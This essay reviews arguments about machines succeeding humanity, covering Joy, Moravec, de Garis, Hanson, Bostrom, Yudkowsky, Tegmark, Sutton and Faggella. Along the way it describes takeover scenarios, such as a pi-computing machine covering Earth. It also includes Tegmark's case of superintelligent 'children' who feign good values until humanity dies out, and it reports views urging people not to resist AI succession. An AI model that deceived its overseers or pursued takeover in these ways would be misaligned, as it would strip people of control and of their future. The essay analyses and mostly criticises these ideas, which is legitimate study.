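Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the forecast much more seriously than these reviewers did, and it frightened him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired in April 2000, he traces his alarm to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with machines. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage predicting that people would leave more and more decisions to machines until they depended on the machines too much to turn them off. Joy found the passage fairly persuasive, then discovered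 that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends.

Joy soon found a similar prediction in *Robot*. He quoted Moravec's passage about the South American marsupials, which Moravec used to illustrate that species almost never survive superior competitors. Moravec concluded that humans should treat such competitors as their heirs, while Joy accepted the premise but concluded that humans shouldn't create them.

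Joy also rejected Moravec's two consolations. He doubted that someone who had moved into a machine would still be human, and thought it likely that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

Joy worried about three technologies: robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, summarised for a local newspaper his warning that they could make humans an endangered species. Joy thought they were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two ways. They would mostly require knowledge, so a small group could misuse them, while a bomb requires rare materials and a large industrial programme. A robot or an engineered germ might also make copies of itself, while a bomb explodes only once.

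Bill Joy had once expected the rapid improvement of computers to end around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that by 2030 they could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough to achieve what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

His solution was "relinquishment", which meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, no longer seeking certain kinds of knowledge. He offered the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents. Governments would have to inspect laboratories and companies, and scientists would have to promise not to work on weapons of mass destruction, much as doctors promise not to harm their patients.

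Joy saw a warning in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Many of its physicists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but almost all of them kept working after Germany surrendered. Joy feared that research on intelligent machines would gain the same momentum, with profit as an extra motive.

Joy's precedents are not very encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Biological weapons are also easier to give up than intelligent machines, because they are not very useful to most armies, while intelligent machines would make their owners rich. But Joy's proposal could do some good even if it only delayed the research. Moravec thought that writing laws for the machines would be the most important work humanity ever did, and a delay would leave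 more time to do it well.

In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists predicted a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. Brown and Duguid thought both groups had made the mistake of predicting a technology's future without asking how society would respond to it.

This is a fair criticism of Moravec, who often wrote as if people would buy whatever was for sale. It is less damaging to Joy, because much of society's response to nuclear weapons consisted of treaties, inspections and public warnings from scientists, and he was asking for the same again.

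### The Stanford debate

Joy and Moravec argued about this in person at Stanford University on 1 April 2000. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had brought them together with Kurzweil and several others to discuss the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

Moravec thought the opposition came largely from fear of change, because people know how to live as they are but not what they will become. He compared the new technologies to dynamite, which he said must have worried Alfred Nobel too. In a sense dynamite also reproduces itself, he argued, because knowledge of how to make it passes from person to person. Some people use explosives to kill, but societies have developed ways to limit the damage, much as animals evolved immune systems after germs appeared. If someone released an engineered disease, Moravec expected considerable damage at first, but then a thousand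 times as many people would work on stopping it as had created it. He also thought people could escape biological dangers altogether by becoming machines.

A thousandfold advantage helps less than it seems to against something that copies itself, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. If a disease doubles every three days, it grows more than a thousandfold in a month, so the defenders have to act early or find a defence that can spread as fast. Animal immune systems also evolved through trial and error that killed countless individuals, but there is only one human civilisation to experiment on.

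In his essay, Joy had already considered the artificial immune system that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed as a defence against runaway machines. Joy feared that it might malfunction, as a real one does in autoimmune disease, and attack the living things it was supposed to protect.

Moravec also told the audience that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero". He took one of his reasons from Joy, who had pointed out that people could develop them on a small scale without special materials. His other reason was competition. A company that improves a process even slightly grows at the expense of its rivals, and American manufacturers in the 1980s had the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate".

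These reasons don't fit together as well as Moravec thought. A government may be unable to find every secret laboratory, but it can usually stop companies from selling a product openly, and without open sales the product gives its maker much less advantage over law-abiding rivals. So even a ban that some people evaded could weaken the competition that was supposed to make the ban hopeless. It would do much less against the small groups that Joy feared most, or against a government that wanted the machines for its army.

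Moravec then turned to his planned subject, the future of robots. Before 2010 he hoped to see a robot vacuum cleaner that would map a house, clean it while nobody was home, and empty itself at a docking station. It would need about 1,000 MIPS, which he considered roughly equivalent to a guppy's brain. Household robots with arms would follow, and then his four generations of universal robots. Vacuum cleaners like this are now common, although the ones that empty themselves arrived several years later than he hoped. They also show why Joy's proposal is difficult to carry out, since few people would think of banning research on robot vacuum cleaners.

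### A war over whether to build them

Moravec expected people to get used to the machines, but Hugo de Garis thought people might kill each other over them first. De Garis led a group at Utah State University that was trying to build artificial brains, and he described such a conflict in *The Artilect War* (2001). An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is a machine with godlike intelligence. De Garis was torn about his own work because he thought building artilects was a magnificent goal but was terrified of what they might do.

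De Garis expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by 2020, which chip makers didn't achieve. An apple-sized memory would then hold about 10²⁴ bits. That is a billion times Moravec's estimate for a brain, but de Garis predicted machines trillions of trillions of times as intelligent as people. To make up the difference, he relied on faster hardware and on quantum computers, which he said could often do 2ᴺ operations with N bits in the time an ordinary computer takes for one. This overstates what quantum computers can do, because reading out the answer gives only one result. They have a large advantage only on certain kinds of problem.

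His account of the politics doesn't depend on those numbers. In it, household robots get cleverer with each model, and their owners start to wonder where it will end. The United States and China can't stop development, because each fears the other's robot soldiers. Humanity gradually splits into two camps. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and think it would be a "cosmic tragedy" for evolution to stop at the human level. "Terrans" want to forbid them, because an artilect might one day decide that people are pests.

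The Cosmists' hopes resemble Moravec's. De Garis considered the argument that artilects would respect us as their parents, and agreed that they might. But he argued that nobody could be sure, since we swat mosquitoes without hesitation even though they are far more intricate than anything we can build. The Terrans believe the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build an artilect.

De Garis expected this quarrel to end in a war that would kill billions. The Terrans would attack to save the human species, and the Cosmists would see the attack coming and arm themselves.

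A war on that scale is hard to justify by counting lives. There were about 6 billion people in 2001. If artilects had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing them would save 600 million lives on average, fewer than a war that killed 2 billion would take. The chance would have to be above a third for such a war to save more lives than it took. If Terrans also counted all the people who might live in future, even a tiny risk to humanity could seem to justify an enormous war. Cosmists could make the same argument by counting all the artilects who might never exist.

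The Terrans would have little reason to accept Moravec's exile rule as a compromise if they believed the rest of his forecast. The rule would let the Cosmists leave and build their machines in space, but Moravec predicts that the machines in space will eventually come back for the Earth.

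## 1998 to 2014: the same expansion described as a catastrophe

The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a different question from Joy and de Garis, who feared what intelligent machines would do to people. They asked what the machines would do with the universe once they had it. All three took seriously an expansion much like the one Moravec predicted, and none minded that the colonists would be machines, but they saw no reason to trust his assurance that the result would be good.

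Bostrom borrowed from Moravec most openly. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) suggests that a race to colonise space could eventually turn everything within reach into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. From outside, this might look like "a sphere of technological structure" spreading from Earth at a significant fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom cites *Robot* for the sphere, *Mind Children* for the phrase "mind children" and Hanson for the race. Moravec had described trade, art and resurrected ancestors inside the sphere, but Bostrom writes only that the lives inside it, "if any", would depend on how the process starts and what drives it.

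### A race that selects for speed

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models what might drive this expansion. In the model, "seeds" land at "oases", such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists want different things, and each colony makes its own decisions. Hanson asks which colonists will be at the frontier after a very long time.

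Suppose a colony that has grown for a time s has resources R(s). Each seed costs C to launch, and the colony must launch A seeds for one to survive the trip. On average, it has

G = R(s) / (C × A)

surviving offspring. If G is above 1 at the frontier, colonists there could launch a little earlier, or send their seeds a little farther, and still leave descendants. Sooner or later some of them will, and they will pull ahead of everyone else. This goes on until G falls to 1. At a stable frontier, only one seed from each colony survives on average, however many it launches.

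For example, suppose oases are 10 light years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Patient colonists grow for 100 years and launch a million sturdy seeds, half of which arrive. Hasty colonists grow for 20 years and launch a thousand flimsy ones, of which one arrives. The patient colonists have 500,000 times as many offspring per step, but each step takes them 120 years, compared with 40 for the hasty ones. After 1,200 years, the hasty line is 300 light years out and the patient line is 100.

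Frontier colonists would also give up a great deal for tougher seeds. If seeds die at a constant rate per light year, doubling their toughness reduces A to its square root. So if only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the trip, a million seeds twice as tough are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

This holds whatever the colonists value. An Ex whose constitution tells it to spend ten years composing music at every stop can do so, but it will fall behind the frontier. Moravec's Exes meet all of Hanson's conditions, since they differ from each other, answer to nobody and take whatever matter they reach first.

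The two forecasts differ most in what happens behind the frontier. Moravec expected the interior to fill with a cyberspace, while Hanson expected it to be almost empty. In Hanson's forecast, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' urge to hurry, so they use up whatever grows quickly and leave. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

Such a wave of colonisation might already have passed us. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars had found no sign that anything was capturing even 1 per cent of their light. That is odd if advanced civilisations use everything, as Moravec's do, but Hanson's racing colonists would ignore starlight if collecting it brought returns too slowly.

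Hanson admitted that leaving out slower waves of colonists with different preferences might be the model's most serious gap. A cyberspace could be one of these waves, living on resources the first wave left unused. At 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume. When Wei Dai, a fellow member of a mailing list, suggested that colonists might need to hurry only at the borders between regions, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long. The model therefore allows for Moravec's cyberspace interior but gives no reason to expect one.

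Hanson's analysis suggests that the Exes might leave home too early. As long as a colony doubles its resources every year, waiting another year doubles the number of seeds it can launch, which may be worth more than a year's head start. Hanson found that, under fairly general conditions, colonists who want their descendants to stay at the front of the expansion shouldn't leave in earnest until growth at home slows down.

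Hanson's paper neither cites nor thanks Moravec, and it credits the idea to a comment by Carl Feynman. But Hanson certainly knew Moravec's work. He announced the paper on 17 March 1998, and the next day he and Moravec began arguing about the timing of AI, in an exchange recorded in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). Moravec said there that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them", and the two didn't discuss expansion. Their forecasts are similar, but this evidence doesn't show that Hanson took the idea from Moravec.

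Moravec also accepted much of Hanson's premise. In May 2000, Hanson told the mailing list how much he liked a passage from Moravec's essay *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction*. In it, Moravec repeats his point that no immortal can stay the same, and adds that minds with different starting points could end up in the same form. He concludes that it ultimately makes no difference whether our machines carry on alone or with uploaded humans, because the end results will be "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves". This is also a selection effect, which Moravec advised embracing.

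If he had wanted to defend the colonists' values instead, he could have pointed out that selection acts on what colonists do, whatever their reasons. A colonist who wants a galaxy full of happy people can see that racing now will win more room for them later, and so will race as hard as a colonist who cares only about speed.

But colonists can't enjoy themselves on the way without falling behind. If a colony doubles every year, devoting 1 per cent of its resources to music delays its launch by about five days. After a thousand stops, the music lovers are 14 years behind. To keep up, they would have to save all their music for later and remember for thousands of generations why they were hurrying. Checking their copies for errors would help machines remember, but Exes also redesign themselves, and one that forgot its purpose would not fall behind.

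In reply to Hanson, *Space races* points out that the selection would also be weaker with very long jumps like those Armstrong and Sandberg proposed. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". If they set common rules before the colonists scatter, they may avoid a free-for-all.

### A rich civilisation with nobody in it

Hanson's colonists might still be conscious, but in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers whether competition could eliminate consciousness too. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after Voltaire's optimist Pangloss, that we can trust evolution to keep improving things because it has led from mindless cells to creatures that think and love.

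Moravec came close to this when he compared our replacement by superminds to our replacement of bacteria. Bostrom objects that the good record may be luck. Even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it survived, and would see a record of success. He also objects that even a dependable trend can end when conditions change.

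Bostrom describes two ways it could end. In the first, people upload their minds, make copies and learn to separate mental abilities into modules. An upload that is slow at arithmetic can rent an arithmetic module, later a language module, and eventually an "executive" module to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

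What remains could be an enormously productive economy of modules in which nobody feels anything, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society". A company is also complicated enough to own property, make plans and sue people, but most of us don't think it has feelings beyond those of the people in it.

Moravec's uploaded humans make similar purchases in cyberspace, but he expected the result to be a wonderfully clear mind, while Bostrom thought there might be no mind left. Bostrom cites *Mind Children* and *Robot* in a note to his suggestion that there might be no niche for minds like ours, but only as speculations about the "future ecology of intelligent agents". He doesn't credit Moravec with the outsourcing scenario.

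In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. We enjoy jokes, sport, friendship and sex because people who enjoyed them did well in the past. In future, the winners might be those who work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Copying makes this more likely. Suppose the number of uploads doubles every year while they expand at the speed of light from a sphere one light year in radius. After a century, the sphere's volume has grown by a factor of about a million, but the population has grown by a factor of about 10³⁰. Unless something limits copying, income per upload falls until uploads can barely afford to exist and have no time for hobbies.

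Play may not survive as a way of showing off. The peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy peacock can grow one. But many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Uploads could also hire an auditor to inspect their minds instead of relying on displays. And some displays aren't worth keeping. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. These doubts also apply to the small market for human-flavoured art that Moravec expected in the cyberspace.

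Bostrom agrees with Moravec that machines can have minds and that competition could shape them. He also says that replacing biological humans would not in itself make the outcome bad. In a note to the longer version of *The Future of Humanity*, he writes that human extinction might not be a disaster if new forms of intelligent life carried on and expanded what we valued. So he accepts the idea of mind children as long as they have lives worth living. His argument doesn't depend on pattern identity, because he is asking whether anyone is conscious at all, regardless of who they used to be.

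Moravec's account of consciousness gives him a reasonable answer to the first scenario, because minds that bargain with each other may still need a story about themselves. Bostrom allows that modules might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, because the modules have to fit one another. Some of the future's inhabitants could then be conscious. But this doesn't help with the second scenario, since a mind with an accurate story about itself can still be miserable in its work.

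Bostrom suggests another way out, in which advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting their partners scan and adjust their motives. If some minds that still enjoyed life joined the winning side in a war, their allies could never turn on them afterwards. This is a better guarantee than Moravec's reliance on reputation, because it holds even when betrayal would be to an ally's advantage. However, the fun-loving minds need something to offer when the alliance forms, and they would have more to offer before competition had weakened them.

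### The one power that could stop it

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, his term for a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or a shared moral code that enforces itself. It could tax outsourcing instead of banning it and use the money to support minds that enjoy their lives, so that enjoying life would no longer put anyone at a disadvantage.

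A single country or star system couldn't do this for long, because its taxes would slow its growth and a neighbour without them would overtake it. A market wouldn't do it either, even if everybody wanted happy minds to exist in a million years. Each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so most people would spend their money on something else.

Bostrom thinks competition destroys the things we care about, so someone has to be strong enough to overrule it. This is nearly the opposite of Moravec's antitrust plan, which relied on competition to keep the machines in check. Moravec's pensions and taxes resemble Bostrom's subsidies but apply only on Earth.

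Moravec would naturally object that nobody could govern a galaxy, where messages take tens of thousands of years. Bostrom answers that a singleton could send out only colonists that truly want to obey its basic laws and to pass that wish on. It could also wait to expand until it knew how to build them. That seems possible in principle, and a singleton with no rivals nearby would lose little by waiting. Waiting would be much harder on Moravec's timetable, in which rival companies scatter into space by about the middle of this century.

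A singleton is dangerous too. Bostrom worries that it could become a permanent, global oppressive regime, and a singleton with a foolish goal might be worse still. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made this danger famous. The encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom* gives one of his examples, a machine whose goal is to calculate pi. Because pi has infinitely many digits, the machine always has a use for another computer, and it might cover the Earth with its facilities within days.

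Here computronium is a catastrophe from the start. Moravec's Exes build computers to outthink their rivals. The pi machine has no rivals, but it would still build much the same sphere and use all of it for one pointless calculation. A distant astronomer might not be able to tell the two spheres apart.

*Superintelligence* also returns to the uninhabited society in a chapter on futures with many competing powers. Raemon (2022) uses a version of the passage as an epigraph in *Takeoff & Takeover*, a collection of essays about AI. That version describes a society of economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit" and ends with "A Disneyland with no children."

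Avoiding both dangers would be difficult. Competition may gradually eliminate whatever doesn't help a mind compete, and the power that could prevent this must have the right goals, because nobody will be able to correct it. So it matters a great deal how precisely those goals have to match ours.

### Losing one value out of many

In the 1990s Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to work out what was right. He later came to believe that it might understand our morality perfectly well and not care about it. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals inherited from us reliably and in detail. The inheritance must include metamorals, his term for the standards we use to judge and improve our morals.

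He addresses the essay partly to his younger self, who grew up on science fiction in which the villains despise aliens and the heroes welcome minds of every kind. "I once believed them," he writes of those books. He still hopes for a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. But he thinks that such a galaxy will exist only if somebody wants it to, and that most possible minds would want something much duller, such as the largest possible number of paperclips.

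Yudkowsky doesn't name Moravec in the essay, though he had almost certainly read him. In his May 2000 post, Hanson was replying to a message that credited "Eliezer" with finding Moravec's article.

To show how little has to go wrong, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time.
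- A mind that wants our feelings but doesn't care what they are about feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, and never does either.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (He isn't sure that this one is possible.)

We usually think of values as adding up, so that a future with nine-tenths of them would be nine-tenths as good. These examples suggest that some of them multiply:

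worth = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

If any one of them is zero, the result is zero. If there are twenty such values and each has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the move to machines, the chance that all twenty survive is 36 per cent.

This is a serious problem for Moravec's idea that machines will inherit our values because they are our children. Human children don't learn everything they value from their parents. Nobody has to teach a toddler to get bored, enjoy company or dislike pain, because these come with a human brain. Moravec's stepchildren had different genes from his, but they still had human genes. A machine could have an excellent upbringing and still lack the traits that human children are born with.

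Machines will have our books, and Moravec expected them to remember us in great detail. They could still know what people value without wanting it, just as a historian can describe Aztec values without sharing them. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* explains that a machine that could no longer observe humans would need a lot of information in its goals to act acceptably. A machine that can observe humans has that information available, but it still needs a reason to use it.

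Boredom matters especially here because Moravec wanted greater minds to live out more interesting stories than "the same old human soap opera". Yudkowsky argues that trying new things is useful only up to a point, so a successful mind might not keep wanting variety. A gambler with a million turns and a hundred slot machines might try each machine a thousand times, then play the best one for the remaining 900,000 turns. This strategy is efficient, but it would drive a person mad. Moravec's impatience with the soap opera is a human taste, and the Exes might not share it.

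Yudkowsky accepts Moravec's view that machines could take over the universe and that minds very unlike ours could be worth having. He rejects only the hope that machines will inherit good values by being our descendants, or that those values will grow back once they are lost. His argument doesn't depend on competition between machines, since one powerful machine with the wrong goal is enough for a catastrophe.

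Moravec could answer that uploaded humans start with the whole set, including boredom, affection and a sense of humour, whether or not anyone can list everything in it. That is his best reply, and it would be strong if the ex-humans stayed as they were. But he expected most of them to replace much of their minds, and they could lose something essential without noticing.

He could also say that Yudkowsky exaggerates how fragile values are. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile mainly while someone is trying to define them. Once a machine's goals fully include them, they can survive alongside goals we don't share. Whether they do depends on how the machine trades one goal against another. Suppose it divides the universe between things we value, with share a, and paperclips, with share b. It gives half to each if it maximises √a + √b, but everything to paperclips if it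 maximises a + 2b.

A reply in the same discussion points out that things can exist in large quantities without anyone aiming at them, as carbon dioxide does in the modern world. Curiosity, honesty in trade, and something like pleasure and pain might also be by-products of competition, because they are useful to many kinds of mind. This makes a completely worthless future less likely than Yudkowsky suggests, at least if many minds are competing. The argument offers less hope for values that aren't useful, such as kindness to the weak or a love of music.

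Finally, Moravec could refuse to judge the future by human standards. This would fit the essay that Hanson admired, according to which the universe will eventually shape every immortal, whatever it was at first. The answer is consistent, and no argument from human values can refute it. But calling the machines our children would then no longer be a comfort, because aliens in another galaxy who started with very different values could end up with the same descendants.

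## 2015 to 2026: the argument over machine successors

The physicist Max Tegmark presented an appealing version of the idea of machines as our children in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In his "descendants" scenario, superintelligent machines replace humanity, but kindly. Everyone gets a charming robot child who learns from them, adopts their values and makes them proud. A worldwide one-child policy gradually shrinks the human population, while people live so well that they feel like the luckiest generation in history.

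Moravec's comparison between machines and children works better here than in his own forecast, because these machines don't take what living people need. Humanity would also die out slowly. If every couple has one child, each generation is half the size of the one before, so going from eight billion people to one would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

Tegmark then asks how anyone could know that the robot children are sincere. They might be pretending until the last human dies happy, and then start making paperclips. They already have to hide most of their intelligence just to talk to us. Human parents have twenty years to find out what a child is like, and few children could keep up a pretence for that long, but a superintelligent child could.

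Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that in 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Page's view that if we let such minds be free, "the outcome is almost certain to be good".

Speciesism means treating someone worse just because of their species. Someone who tortured conscious robots for fun could fairly be accused of it. But a family that won't give its house to a smarter family isn't prejudiced against them. Similarly, Musk could care about digital minds and still not want them to have the planet.

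### Richard Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Succession". According to Truthdig, he argues that succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) quotes Sutton's talk as advising people to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Truthdig credits Sutton with the remark that machines may "displace us from existence". Both phrases come from Moravec's synopsis of *Robot*, so part of Sutton's case was already in print in the 1990s. Sutton may have been quoting Moravec, and these reports don't show that he presented the words as his own.

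Sutton gave his reasons more fully in September 2025. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, accepted all four steps of the argument.

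Sutton's fourth claim is less certain than it sounds. Among humans, the cleverest people mostly don't run things, and a brilliant mathematician gets one vote like everyone else. The claim is much stronger between species, since chimpanzees have almost no control over what humans do to them. Sutton's argument requires the gap between machines and people to be more like the gap between people and chimpanzees than the gaps among people, and it requires at least some machines to want power.

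The first step in Sutton's argument is true today, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. Governments can agree to forbid one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1963 the United States and Britain agreed with the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, while both sides still aimed missiles at each other.

Sutton also sees succession as a turning point for the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now designing minds. He argues that plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas we will understand the minds we design and can improve them deliberately. This doesn't describe current AI very well, because developers train neural networks without knowing in detail how the finished networks work. If machines take over soon, nobody will understand our successors, which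 was one of Patel's worries.

Sutton thought we could choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring, and whether to be proud of them or horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship is little reason to welcome them, because the Nazis were human too, and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton said he was open to change because he thought the current situation was "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone who disliked the tsar in 1900 would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting it.

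Patel proposed giving machines good values, as parents try to do with their children. When Sutton asked whether any values are universal, Patel said he didn't think so, but that we can still teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton largely agreed, and added that we should want any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is a big concession, and it is hard to reconcile with his first step, because no one could ensure humanity's consent if no one can decide for humanity.

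Sutton's other statements vary in their optimism. At a 2023 event in Toronto, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents. In a Singapore talk covered by NUS News in *Experience beats knowledge*, he said he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades and called the result an "unalloyed good". He conceded to Patel that some successions would be bad. In the abstract of his 2026 lecture *The future of AI*, he again calls AI the inevitable next step for the universe and asks people to meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

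In the same abstract, Sutton says centralised control based on fear is a mistake with AI for the same reason it is with people, and he prefers decentralised cooperation. Such cooperation has worked well among people, who are roughly equal in ability and need each other. Moravec shows what can happen when neither condition holds in his account of newly arrived ex-humans, who had nothing to offer their stronger neighbours.

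### What would make a successor worthy?

Moravec was using the phrase "worthy successor" by July 1991. The abstract of his *The Universal Robot* ends its forecast with robots that reason like humans. At that point, he wrote, "depending on your point of view", humanity will have either produced a worthy successor or shaken off some of its inherited limits and become something new. He kept the first half of that sentence almost unchanged in *The Age of Robots* two years later. He offered no test of worthiness, but he seemed to consider a robot worthy if it could do everything we do and had learned it from us.

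Moravec expected people to have household robots for decades before machines could reason. By December 2026, language models could reason, write software and prove hard theorems, but robots that could do general housework were still not a normal household purchase. The 1991 essay contains a good explanation of why reasoning might come first. Moravec observed that reasoning is "much easier than perceiving and acting", because sight and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand. He estimated that computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at dealing with the physical world. He still put reasoning last because the reasoning programs of the time needed small amounts of clean information, and he thought only a robot's internal model of its surroundings could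 supply enough of it. Language models got their information from text, which people had already cleaned up by writing it. Moravec's hardware forecast was good and his remark about reasoning was even better, but his timetable for robots was badly wrong.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has since made "worthy successor" the name of a movement. He may not have taken the phrase from Moravec, and he uses it more strictly. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with members of think tanks that advise the US government. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and he thinks we should let AI carry the flame further if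 it can.

Faggella sets two main conditions for a worthy successor. It has to be conscious, which excludes Bostrom's rich civilisation with no conscious beings in it. It also has to keep discovering new kinds of value, which excludes a machine that repeats one blissful moment forever. The topics listed for his January interview with Nonzero (2026) include "succession scenarios to avoid", so he doesn't welcome every machine that might take over.

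These conditions are sensible and would have improved Moravec's case, but nobody knows how to check either one. Asking the machine is not enough, because its answer may reflect incentives or instructions rather than whether it is conscious. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that AI personas that claim to be conscious can win protection and resources from users, while companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious.

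Even a good test might pass more unworthy successors than worthy ones. Suppose one in twenty of the superintelligences we could build would be worthy, and a test gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 45 of the 50 worthy ones would pass, but so would 95 of the 950 unworthy ones, so only about a third of those that passed would be worthy. Since a handover may be impossible to reverse, someone who sincerely wanted a worthy successor would have a strong reason to go slowly.

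Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022, argues in a passage quoted by Kulveit that thermodynamics favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and that e/acc should help this process along. But a forest fire turns energy into entropy much faster than a forest does, and few people would consider the fire an improvement. It's also unclear why the process would need anyone's help if physics favours it so strongly.

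Verdon's followers disagree about what this means for people. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has written that e/acc is "not 'replace humans with robots'", while Verdon has agreed that the consciousness its supporters hope to preserve needn't be human.

An AI company researcher at Faggella's symposium told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them. This resembles Moravec's hope that we would survive as information, but much less of us would survive. Moravec wanted the machines to keep the pattern of each person, while a language model keeps a mixture of what people wrote, and most people who have ever lived wrote nothing.

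A Vox article objects to measuring humanity on a cosmic scale. It argues that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us." This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we should disappear for the universe's sake, since the universe has no interests. It is a weaker reply to Faggella, because conscious machines would be valuable to themselves too. The argument supports people's claim to go on living, but it doesn't show that they should always come first.

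The article is less convincing when it treats the symposium as proof that the view is no longer fringe, because not everyone who attended held that view. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

### Do successors need an empty Earth?

Most of these arguments are reasons for wonderful machines to exist, but not for people to stop existing. *A Case Against Successionism for Galaxy Brain Gavin*, a forum post, distinguishes a strong view, in which AI may destroy human civilisation because it is the next step in evolution, from a weak one, in which AI is in charge and humans survive. The post describes a hypothetical superintelligent "Gavin" and raises the question of why he and his friends couldn't control everything and still leave humans alive.

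Even if machine minds were enormously valuable, that would not make human extinction good. Suppose a galaxy of blissful machine minds is worth a trillion times as much as the Earth. The machines could leave us the Earth and lose only a trillionth of that value. In Moravec's scenario, humans eventually lose their reserve because competition drives somebody to take it. Someone who accepts that argument might predict our extinction without having a reason to welcome it, and someone who rejects it might hope for both the galaxy and the Earth.

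A commenter in another forum debate, *Alignment and Succession*, makes a similar point using forests as an analogy. The commenter would be delighted by a much better forest and happy to replace many poorer ones with it, but wouldn't want it to replace every forest, because variety has value.

Hanson thinks hostility toward machine successors is a mistake. His 2023 Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, credits the phrase "mind children" to both Moravec and Marvin Minsky. He asks readers to imagine that some of our descendants will live in space and others on Earth. Once both groups exist, each might reasonably favor itself. But nobody lives in space yet, so evolution can't have given us a general reason to prefer one kind of descendant. He thinks the same is true of humans and AIs, which he sees as descendants spreading out into the space of possible minds.

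Hanson allows one exception, which is that some hostility to space people might make sense for those who expect their own descendants to do badly in space. For AI, this exception seems to cover nearly everyone, because most people expect any grandchildren they have to be biological, and those grandchildren will not compete well with superintelligent machines.

In a later interview with Info-Tech Research Group, *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, Hanson places AI in a longer history in which farmers replaced foragers and industry replaced farmers. He concludes that people who belong to an old way of life should try to join the new one. Foragers' children could learn to farm and farmers' children could take factory jobs, but joining the machines would require something like uploading. Whether a person could join them that way depends again on whether the upload would be the same person.

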